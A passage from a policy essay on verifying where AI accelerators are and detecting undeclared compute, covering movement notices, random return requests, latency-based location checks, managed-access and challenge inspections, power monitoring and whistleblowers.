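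But with 100 movements a week, a site would have about 200 pending at any time. An operator could file notices for devices it had no intention of moving and use them to explain gaps. Each notice should therefore give the serial numbers, the destination and a narrow range of dates, and lapse if the device hasn't left by then. The recipient should confirm the delivery separately.

The draft makes an exception for emergencies. A state that moves accelerators for safety or security reasons must notify the technical body and the treaty's executive council "as soon as practicable", and the technical body then verifies that the transfer took place as reported. Some exception is necessary, because an operator shouldn't have to wait 14 days to move $100 million of equipment out of a flooding building. But the draft doesn't set a deadline for the notice, so an operator might report an emergency move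 only after inspectors found the hall empty.

Inspectors can test such a claim. If the company says that a coolant leak at B forced it to move 5,000 devices to A, then A should now hold 10,000. They could also look for the leak. A firm 24-hour deadline for notice, with a list of serial numbers, would make it harder to invent an emergency afterwards.

Groups of up to 16 H100s are a harder case. Under the draft, they can stay outside monitored facilities, but owners may not combine them into larger groups or rotate them among sites to defeat monitoring. Without that rule, someone with 48 H100s could run them together and move 16 to each of two other addresses whenever an inspection seemed likely. Two hours' notice would be enough to unplug them and drive them across a city.

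The ban on rotation would be hard to enforce because small groups of chips don't have to be in the register. An inspector who finds 16 H100s in an office has no list showing where they were last week. Inspectors could record serial numbers on every visit and look for the same device at several addresses, but a match might only mean that the owner had moved office. Scher and colleagues considered registering every such chip and decided against it. They expect few to remain outside the larger groups, and they rely partly on whistleblowers to report new ones. Registration would burden small owners, but without it the ban depends heavily on people reporting violations.

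### Random return requests

In a random return request, randomly chosen devices must reach a nearby embassy or similar office within 24 to 48 hours, so the inspector does not have to travel. Fist and Grunewald proposed the method in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), and Avellar and Grunewald developed it for use by BIS. Embassy staff check the devices against export and inventory records and send them back. A late or missing device leads to an investigation or a site visit.

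The request names particular devices, so the company in the example can't substitute others. If BIS requested ten of the company's 10,000 declared accelerators, the chance that the company still had all ten would be about one in 1,000. However, the method shows only that a device could reach the embassy in time, not whether it came from A or B.

It may also fail to detect diversion to a nearby country. A flight from Shenzhen to Singapore takes about four hours, and an H100 module fits in hand luggage. A smuggler with a cooperative buyer could remove the module in the morning, fly it to Singapore and have it at the embassy the next day. Avellar and Grunewald suggest requiring an established courier, such as FedEx or DHL, so that the company can't easily ship the device from an unauthorised place. This would expose a parcel posted in Shenzhen, but a passenger could still carry the module to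 Singapore and post it there undetected.

A smuggler would struggle to do this repeatedly. The buyer might have resold the device, or might be unwilling to stop a cluster to help, and each trip risks a customs search. BIS could make it harder by requesting 20 devices at once within 24 hours. But honest companies also miss short deadlines, especially if their data centre is far from an embassy or the request arrives before a public holiday.

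A company that can't retrieve a requested device might put its serial number on another one. Embassy staff would probably accept a convincing forged label on a genuine H100, because the hardware looks right. To detect the swap, they would have to power on the device and request an attestation, and a module from an eight-device server needs a compatible board. Embassies could send some devices to a laboratory for this test. Avellar and Grunewald would start in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia, where BIS could concentrate its trained staff and equipment.

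Technicians can't remove a single accelerator from a GB200 NVL72 as they would an H100 module. The smallest practical unit is a liquid-cooled tray of four accelerators, and removing it could interrupt work on the other 68 if software was using the rack as a single machine. A tray is harder to smuggle back on a passenger flight, so the result is more convincing, but owners would object much more strongly. For such racks, BIS would often do better to send an officer.

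Avellar and Grunewald argue that requesting devices for inspection would add little to the work of ordinary repairs, since about 0.45% of accelerators need replacing each year. BIS could also lend the owner a replacement while the requested device was away. A fleet of 10,000 would need about 45 replacements a year, so ten requests would be a modest addition. But if only 100 devices were missing, ten requests would have just a 10% chance of including one. For a 95% chance, BIS would need about 295 requests, more than six times the normal number of replacements. The method can therefore detect a company that has sold half its stock with few requests, but detecting one that has sold 1% would take enough requests to burden its honest competitors.

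### Measuring location by reply time

A powered-on accelerator can also give evidence of its location without being moved. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends it a challenge. The accelerator signs its reply with its secret key, and the landmark measures how long the reply takes to arrive. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives 4 milliseconds after the challenge was sent, the signal travelled for at most 2 milliseconds each way, so the device is no more than 400 kilometres away.

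A signal from a landmark in Singapore would take at least 26 milliseconds to reach a device in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, and return, however good the connection. Satellite navigation would be less useful because its signals often can't penetrate a data centre's walls and an attacker can fake them, as Mulligan (2025) notes in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

The operator can slow the reply, but this makes the device appear farther away. With a delay of 200 milliseconds, the device could be almost anywhere on Earth. Mulligan writes that such a wide range would be a warning sign. A bad network might produce the same result even if the operator is honest, so inspectors should repeat the measurement before drawing conclusions.

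Making a device appear closer is harder, but Avellar and Grunewald warn that an operator might do it with private fibre and fast connections. Ordinary internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues, so a system that converts delay to distance using typical speeds will underestimate the distance of a device on a direct private line. The system can avoid this by always using the fastest physically possible signal speed, but its estimates are then less precise. An attacker who took over a landmark could falsify the times directly, so the landmarks need protection too.

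The method distinguishes distant countries well but neighbouring ones poorly. Singapore and the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru are about 25 kilometres apart, which adds only a quarter of a millisecond to the round trip. Sites A and B in the example are probably 300 kilometres apart, so inspectors could tell them apart using landmarks close to each. If inspectors challenged all 10,000 declared devices within the same hour, only 5,000 would respond, and the company would have to claim that the other 5,000 were switched off.

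Avellar and Grunewald report that developers have built a basic prototype for the H100, and that Nvidia has confirmed it is working on its own version. Nvidia's software would measure the delay between an accelerator and servers that Nvidia runs. It will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 and GB200. Nvidia calls its software for managing data-centre fleets "opt-in", and smugglers would have no reason to use it. A licence could require customers to use it, but BIS would still depend on measurements by a company that profits from selling the accelerators. China would be unlikely to accept those measurements under a treaty.

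Verifying location with landmarks costs little compared with visits. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. Even $12.5 million is less than 3% of the budget requested for BIS. Mulligan cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks could provide good accuracy worldwide.

None of these checks work while an accelerator is in transit or in a warehouse. A new device may cross two borders and spend six months in a box before anyone connects it. Many of the servers allegedly diverted in the Super Micro case may never have run at the declared site, so a location system would have received no reply from them. It would also receive no reply from the thousands of genuine accelerators that companies are storing until a data centre has power.

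A licence could require each device to respond within perhaps 90 days of delivery, unless an inspector has seen it in storage. BIS could then focus its return requests on devices that had never responded or had recently stopped responding. A company can send a boxed accelerator to an embassy without interrupting any work, so it would have little excuse for missing the deadline.

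## What inspectors may see and which places they may enter

An inspector who arrives before anyone can move the hardware still needs permission to look at it. Operators have good reasons to limit what visitors see, and governments decide whether to admit foreign inspectors. The mandate for a visit may also cover only certain rooms or goods. Each of these limits can leave an operator somewhere to put undeclared accelerators.

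### What operators want to protect

Many data centres hold model weights that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce. Baker and colleagues say verification most needs to protect models, data and code, especially from theft. An inspector can't read weights by looking at a server, so walking through the hall with a barcode scanner poses little risk. Inspectors pose more risk when they connect equipment, run software or see a screen.

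Operators also want to hide things that a visitor can see. Names on locked cages identify customers, and the cabling between racks could show a competitor how the company links thousands of accelerators. A thief or saboteur would want to know where the cameras and guards are. Some checks reveal more of this to an inspector than others.

| Check | What the inspector needs | What it could reveal | A way to limit that |
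| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counting servers and reading their labels | A walk through the hall | Layout, security and customers' names | An agreed route, with covers over names and cabling |
| Reading module labels | An opened server, usually switched off | The design of custom servers | The operator's technician removes the storage drives and opens the case |
| Reading numbers through software | A running server and a login | Which programs are running and how busy the devices are | A display of serial numbers only |
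| Attestation | A powered device and a way to send it a challenge | Firmware versions | A connection that both sides have examined |
| Measuring power | A meter on the supply | When the site is busy, and possibly with what | A report of totals only |

Inspectors do not need to see model weights or customers' data for any of these checks. Turning off a server before opening it reduces the risk to the operator, because an accelerator's memory loses its contents without power. Software readings are harder to agree on, because neither side trusts the other's software. As a compromise, both sides could examine the code of the inspectors' program, then run it on a server with no storage drives or network connection.

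*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists chips' activity logs and records of large training runs among the things data-centre inspections might cover. These would help establish what a site did with its accelerators, but an agreement that only counts accelerators could leave them out, and operators would probably accept it more readily if it did.

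### Managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention uses managed access to protect chemical companies' secrets. Inspectors enter the site, but the host may protect whatever is unrelated to chemical weapons. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* contains the rules for challenge inspections, which would be fairly easy to adapt to a data centre.

Suppose an operator has declared accelerators in halls 1 and 2. It says that hall 3 contains 200 racks of ordinary servers belonging to a bank, and that engineers in hall 4 are testing a secret server design.

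1. The operator briefs the inspectors, gives them a floor plan and says what it considers sensitive. At most declared chemical sites, the briefing and the discussion of the inspection plan may take no more than three hours.
2. Staff clear papers from desks, log off computers and cover sensitive equipment.
3. In hall 3, inspectors choose 20 racks to examine. The annex calls this random selective access. The host can limit how many places inspectors enter, but the inspectors choose which.
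4. A reader compares each serial number with the register and displays only "match" or "no match". Similarly, a chemical plant may restrict the analysis of a sample to whether banned or controlled chemicals are present.
5. Only one inspector enters hall 4. The annex allows this in exceptional cases.
6. If anything remains closed or covered, the operator has to make "every reasonable effort" to show that it is irrelevant. It might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look in from the doorway.

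Covering equipment during an inspection is a much bigger problem in a data centre than in a chemical plant. Inspectors can still find a tank of nerve agent if the plant's control computer is covered, but in a data centre the computers are what they are looking for. One covered rack could contain 72 accelerators. Operators should therefore be able to cover screens, cabling and names, but inspectors should still be able to choose any rack to be opened.

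Random selection also works poorly if the undeclared equipment is all in one place. If one of the bank's 200 racks contained accelerators, examining 20 would give inspectors only a 10% chance of finding it. A power reading for every rack would help more, because a busy GB200 rack draws far more electricity than a typical rack of ordinary servers, but it wouldn't reveal accelerators that were switched off.

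The host may take account of constitutional limits on searches, but it may not use them to conceal a violation. In their final report, inspectors must assess how much access and cooperation they received. A data-centre inspector should do the same. If the inspector matched 9,000 devices but the operator kept hall 4 closed, the report should include both facts.

### Video inspections

Operators may prefer video inspections to visits, and video also saves inspectors the journey. Avellar and Grunewald rate video methods as moderately effective and visits as highly effective. They describe fixed cameras, which can watch a hall continuously, and walkthroughs, in which an employee carries a camera through the building while a remote auditor decides which door, rack or server to open. Walkthroughs need no permanent equipment, so auditors could use them to follow up a warning sign quickly.

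Software can now generate convincing video in real time, so an operator might replace the live feed with fake video of a full hall. To prevent this, Avellar and Grunewald would have the auditor control an encrypted connection and ask staff to do things they couldn't have prepared for, such as holding up a code issued a moment earlier. The camera should also sign its footage with a secret key, to prove which camera recorded it. They identified one commercial model with suitable security hardware but found no confirmation that it embeds the time and location. The IAEA's purpose-built cameras aren't commercially available.

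Even a perfectly secure camera proves only that the picture is real. In the Super Micro case, the smugglers allegedly passed an audit with genuine pictures of dummy servers. An auditor should therefore use a walkthrough to order tests that don't depend on appearance. For example, the auditor could pick a server, have staff connect it, and send it an attestation challenge, while watching for any connection that might relay the challenge elsewhere.

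An inspector on site can notice things that nobody points a camera at, such as a locked door or a thick power cable running into a supposedly empty room. Video is a poor way to inspect a site for the first time, and is probably best for confirming that little has changed since a physical inspection.

### Government officers and private auditors

A BIS officer can compare the hardware in a data hall with licence applications, intelligence and exporters' shipment filings. Private auditors can't see the shipment filings because the government keeps them confidential, though Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could give accredited auditors secure access to the relevant filings. BIS officers also don't depend on the operator for their next contract, as private auditors may.

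Besides easing the shortage of BIS staff, auditors can live near the sites and visit more often. Some operators would also trust them more, because an audit firm can sign a confidentiality agreement and pay damages if it leaks something. A foreign company may reasonably worry that a US official will pass useful information to other parts of the government.

The rules for accrediting auditors are still undecided. BIS should assign the auditors itself and repeat some of their inspections without telling them in advance which ones. If it repeated one in 20 at random, a firm that audited 60 sites would have about a 95% chance of having at least one audit checked.

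A treaty can also restrict inspectors by nationality. The Chemical Weapons Convention bars citizens of the accusing and accused states from the team that conducts a challenge inspection. The accusing state may send an observer, who can make recommendations but sees only what the host allows. An agreement between the United States and China could similarly rely on inspectors from other countries.

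### When the host government has to agree

BIS officers can enter a building in another country only if the host government agrees and the company lets them in. BIS can make the company's cooperation a condition of its licence, but a licence can't bind the host government.

Under a 2004 understanding between the US and China, US officials request end-use checks in China through its Ministry of Commerce, which arranges them and sends its own staff along. The ministry can therefore delay a check by not scheduling it, and by 2022 delays had left BIS unable to verify many Chinese companies.

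In October 2022 BIS set deadlines for host governments to allow checks. If a government hasn't allowed BIS to check a company within 60 days of the request, BIS begins adding the company to its Unverified List. Exporters then can't use licence exceptions to supply the company, and they need a signed statement from it before sending goods that require no licence. If another 60 days pass without a check, BIS begins moving the company to the Entity List, which usually means exporters need a licence to send it any product under US export control.

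The pressure appears to have worked on China, at least for a while. BIS put 31 Chinese organisations on the Unverified List when it announced the policy. The ministry then allowed more checks, and in December 2022 BIS removed about 25 Chinese organisations from the list. At the same time it moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List because Russia was still preventing checks.

The threat is strongest against companies that want to keep buying American goods. A front company that already has its accelerators and plans to close has little to lose. Even when the policy works, the officer may arrive four months after asking to visit, and finding the devices shows only that they are there on the day of the visit.

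Private auditors face the same problem. In March 2023 Chinese authorities raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for its clients, and detained five local employees. An audit firm would be unwise to inspect data centres in China for BIS without the Chinese government's approval.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Even when a site welcomes an inspector, the mandate limits what the inspector can check. If a licence covers 1,000 accelerators in hall 1, a BIS officer can match all 1,000 and correctly report them present, while smuggled accelerators might be running in hall 2, which the officer had no reason or right to enter.

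Something similar happened in Iraq before 1991. Iraq had promised not to build nuclear weapons, and IAEA inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material it had declared, much of it at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad. They found that material in order. But Iraqi scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons elsewhere, including in other buildings at Tuwaitha. The inspectors didn't see this work because they visited only the places where Iraq had declared material.

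The scale of the programme became clear only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and had to accept inspections anywhere in the country. A defector's information helped inspectors find a large effort to enrich uranium. More frequent visits to the declared material would probably have made no difference. Avellar and Grunewald attribute the failure partly to the IAEA's heavy reliance on mechanical checks of known facilities. The agency later began planning inspections around everything it knew about a state's nuclear capabilities.

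For data centres, Baker proposes "undeclared item inspections", in which inspectors monitor the exits and look for chips in areas that supposedly contain none. They would also compare the building with its plans to find secret rooms, and use satellite images to look for undeclared construction. A secret room could be small, since ten GB200 racks, which hold 720 accelerators, would fit in about 30 square metres with space to walk around them. The racks would also need liquid cooling and over a megawatt of power, so inspectors should trace pipes and cables as well as measure walls.

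### Inspections beyond declared sites

Most inspections are routine, meaning inspectors visit declared sites on a schedule or by random selection. A visit implies no accusation, since every operator can expect one. However, routine inspections have the same weakness that Iraq exploited.

Some treaties also allow suspect-site inspections. Under START I, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a short list of plants that could have assembled mobile missiles in secret. Each side could inspect the other's listed plants at short notice, without evidence of a violation. An AI agreement could similarly list closed data centres, factories that assemble servers, and warehouses with unusually large power connections.

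Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member state that thinks another has broken a rule can request a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not. It must name the site, identify the rule and provide supporting information. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The accused state has no right to refuse, but it can cause long delays.

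| Time relative to the team's arrival in the country | What has to happen |
| --- | --- |
| At least 12 hours before | The accused state learns which site the team will inspect |
| Within 12 hours after | It starts recording the vehicles that leave the site |
| Within 24 hours | It accepts the proposed boundary of the site or suggests another |
| Within 36 hours | It brings the team to the boundary (within 24 hours for a declared site) |
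| Within 108 hours | It lets the team inside |

The inspection can then last 84 hours, or longer if the accused state agrees.

With 12 hours' notice, the host could take five days to let inspectors in. The delay matters less for chemicals, which can leave traces in soil, air or dust. Accelerators leave only empty racks and records that the operator controls. The host may also wait 24 hours after the notice before it starts recording departures. At the rates assumed earlier for moving hardware between two sites, staff could remove 5,000 running accelerators in that time.

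Even once inspectors are watching the exits, the Chemical Weapons Convention's verification annex doesn't let them search people or private cars leaving the site. This exemption matters more for AI chips than for chemical weapons factories, because 16 H100 modules would fit in a car. An AI agreement based on these rules would need much shorter deadlines and a right to search bags and cars.

No state has requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Member states have instead asked for less formal missions, in countries including Syria, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. The OPCW told its members in October 2025 that, under the Convention, its staff "cannot initiate any investigation" themselves.

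Syria would have been an obvious case for a challenge inspection. In April 2018 the United States and its allies fired missiles at sites they linked to Syrian chemical weapons. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) repeats a question from the disarmament specialist Paul Walker, who asked why Washington didn't request an inspection if it knew enough about the sites to bomb them. One plausible reason is that the accuser has to share some of its evidence, which could expose its sources. The accuser also looks foolish if inspectors then find nothing, perhaps because the host has cleaned up the site.

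Small administrative omissions could also delay an inspection team by days. By May 2025, 51 states had not named the airport or other entry point that inspectors should use, and about a quarter had not arranged the two-year visas that the Convention requires.

The power to demand an inspection may still deter some violations, but nobody can measure how many. A yearly quota of inspections would be more usable for accelerators. Wasil and colleagues note that New START allowed 18 inspections a year, and neither side had to accuse the other to justify one. If an AI agreement let states use part of their quota on undeclared sites, a state could act on a modest suspicion without starting a diplomatic crisis.

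### Production totals

Even inspectors who may go anywhere have to decide where to go. They can use production records to check whether any accelerators are missing. Suppose manufacturers have delivered 500,000 accelerators to a country, operators there declare 470,000, and inspectors have certified the destruction of 10,000. The remaining 20,000 must either still be in the country or have been smuggled out of it.

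Such totals are feasible because few companies can make advanced accelerators. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only three firms produce high-bandwidth memory and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that joins this memory to the processor.

The owners of 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's worldwide count are known, but knowing who owns a chip does not show where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15% of the total, or about 3 million chips. The catalogue covers only the largest sites, so a more thorough search would locate more chips.

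Public estimates are also too rough to reveal a small hidden stock. A 1% error in the worldwide total is 202,000 chips, enough for several very large data centres. If manufacturers gave inspectors complete lists of serial numbers, inspectors could in principle compare them with the declared chips and find a single undeclared device. In practice, the reliability of this comparison would depend on the quality of the resale records.

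### Power use inside a declared site

Scher and Thiergart suggest power accounting to look for undeclared chips in a known data centre. Inspectors calculate how much electricity the declared chips should use and compare that with the meter reading. If 10,000 H100s and the servers around them use about 1 kilowatt per accelerator, they should draw roughly 10 megawatts before cooling, so a reading of 13 megawatts would need an explanation.

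The prediction is never exact, because power use varies with the work. If inspectors can predict it to within 5%, about 500 undeclared H100s could go undetected. The method is therefore less reliable when undeclared chips draw less than a few per cent of the site's load. That threshold is higher if the site has a mixture of old and new chips or many other computers, as Scher and Thiergart warn. Separate meters for each row or rack would make the margin of error much smaller.

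An operator could also leave 500 declared accelerators idle and use their power for 500 undeclared ones, and the site's total power use would look normal. Inspectors can use power readings to estimate the most computing a site could be doing, but not to count its devices, especially boxed ones.

A fast meter might still show that a hall isn't doing what the operator declared. In training, thousands of accelerators typically calculate together and then pause about once a second to exchange results, so the hall's power use rises and falls rhythmically. Serving a model to users produces no such steady rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that follows this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. With a meter taking at least two readings a second, the detector recognised 96% or more of training runs that the operator did not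 try to hide, at a 1% false-alarm rate.

Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways of disguising the training. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step was effective, hiding the run in up to 73% of five-minute periods. Over a whole day the detector still caught at least 87% of such runs, and in small experiments training with this disguise took roughly two to four times as much computing. The power data came from a simulation, so the detector may do worse in a real building. Other equipment with a similar rhythm can also set it off. An alarm from a hall declared as serving customers would therefore be a good reason to ask for access, but it wouldn't prove a violation.

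### Power use across the grid

Large undeclared sites are easier to find than small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. One image-recognition program they cite found every site above that size in its sample and missed every smaller one. They expect power monitoring to become less effective below the same size, because hospitals, cold stores and other businesses also use a lot of electricity day and night. They think power use would not distinguish a site with 100 H100s from an ordinary business.

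In a later study, *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) is more optimistic. The study examined groups as small as 16 H100s, the draft treaty's limit for unmonitored groups. With cooling, a group of that size draws about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes. Parshall argues that it would stand out on its own meter because it runs at nearly full power all the time, while most businesses use much less at night.

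Utilities have found similar loads before. In British Columbia, illegal cannabis growers were stealing electricity at about 4,000 sites, each using an estimated 20 to 40 kilowatts. The power company BC Hydro compared the electricity entering each part of its network with the total on customers' meters, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

The number of false alarms the method would produce is less certain. Parshall found a nearly constant load in 6 of 796 buildings averaging more than 50 kilowatts in one set of measurements, but in only about 7.5 of 492,000 such buildings in a national model. If the measured share applied nationally, inspectors would have to investigate about 3,700 buildings instead of seven or eight. Either number seems manageable for a national inspectorate. Parshall's evidence on load patterns is more detailed than Koopmanschap and Barten's, so hidden groups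 with their own meters look easier to find than the earlier paper suggests.

A group of accelerators is easier to hide if it draws power through another customer's electricity meter. Parshall assumes that the host would have to use at least five times as much power as the hidden group, and estimates that about 235,000 US sites could hide 16 H100s this way. Power data can't show which of these sites have hidden accelerators, so inspectors would have to visit sites at random. The table gives Parshall's estimates of the number of visits needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one hidden group within two years.

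| Size of the covert training run (operations) | Groups of 16 H100s needed | Inspections a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 13 | About 24,100 |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 131 | About 2,650 |
| 10<sup>27</sup> | 1,313 | About 270 |

Larger runs need more hiding places, which makes them easier to catch. But the draft treaty's limit is 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which two groups could reach in about two years. By the same arithmetic, finding one of them would take about 91,000 inspections a year, while the US workplace-safety agency carries out about 30,000.

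These figures assume that inspectors recognise every hidden group they visit and that they can trust the grid data, which a foreign government might falsify. Parshall also leaves out off-grid electricity. A 26-kilowatt generator fits on a trailer, although running it for two years would take a lot of fuel.

### Whistleblowers and interviews

People who work at a hidden site can give inspectors its address. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes fairly simple to set up, but say their effectiveness depends on how many people are involved and how loyal those people are. A site with 10,000 accelerators needs builders, electricians and technicians, any of whom might reveal it, but two or three people could look after a single group of 16. Parshall estimates that such a group needs a technician's attention only about once a year, so one or two full-time technicians could maintain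 all 131 groups in the table.

Money can encourage people to come forward. Wasil and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties resulting from their information. Three people shared $83 million after reporting that the investment bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. A government that is hiding accelerators could stop employees from contacting inspectors, so Wasil and colleagues also suggest regular in-person interviews. If inspectors interview many employees privately, the operator can't easily tell which one reported something.

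Fear can keep people silent for years. In August 2025, months after Bashar al-Assad's government fell, its former chemical weapons experts told the OPCW about undeclared items at a site in Syria. Inspectors had to postpone their visit because the area wasn't safe, and didn't reach the site until 2026, more than 12 years after Syria's original declaration.
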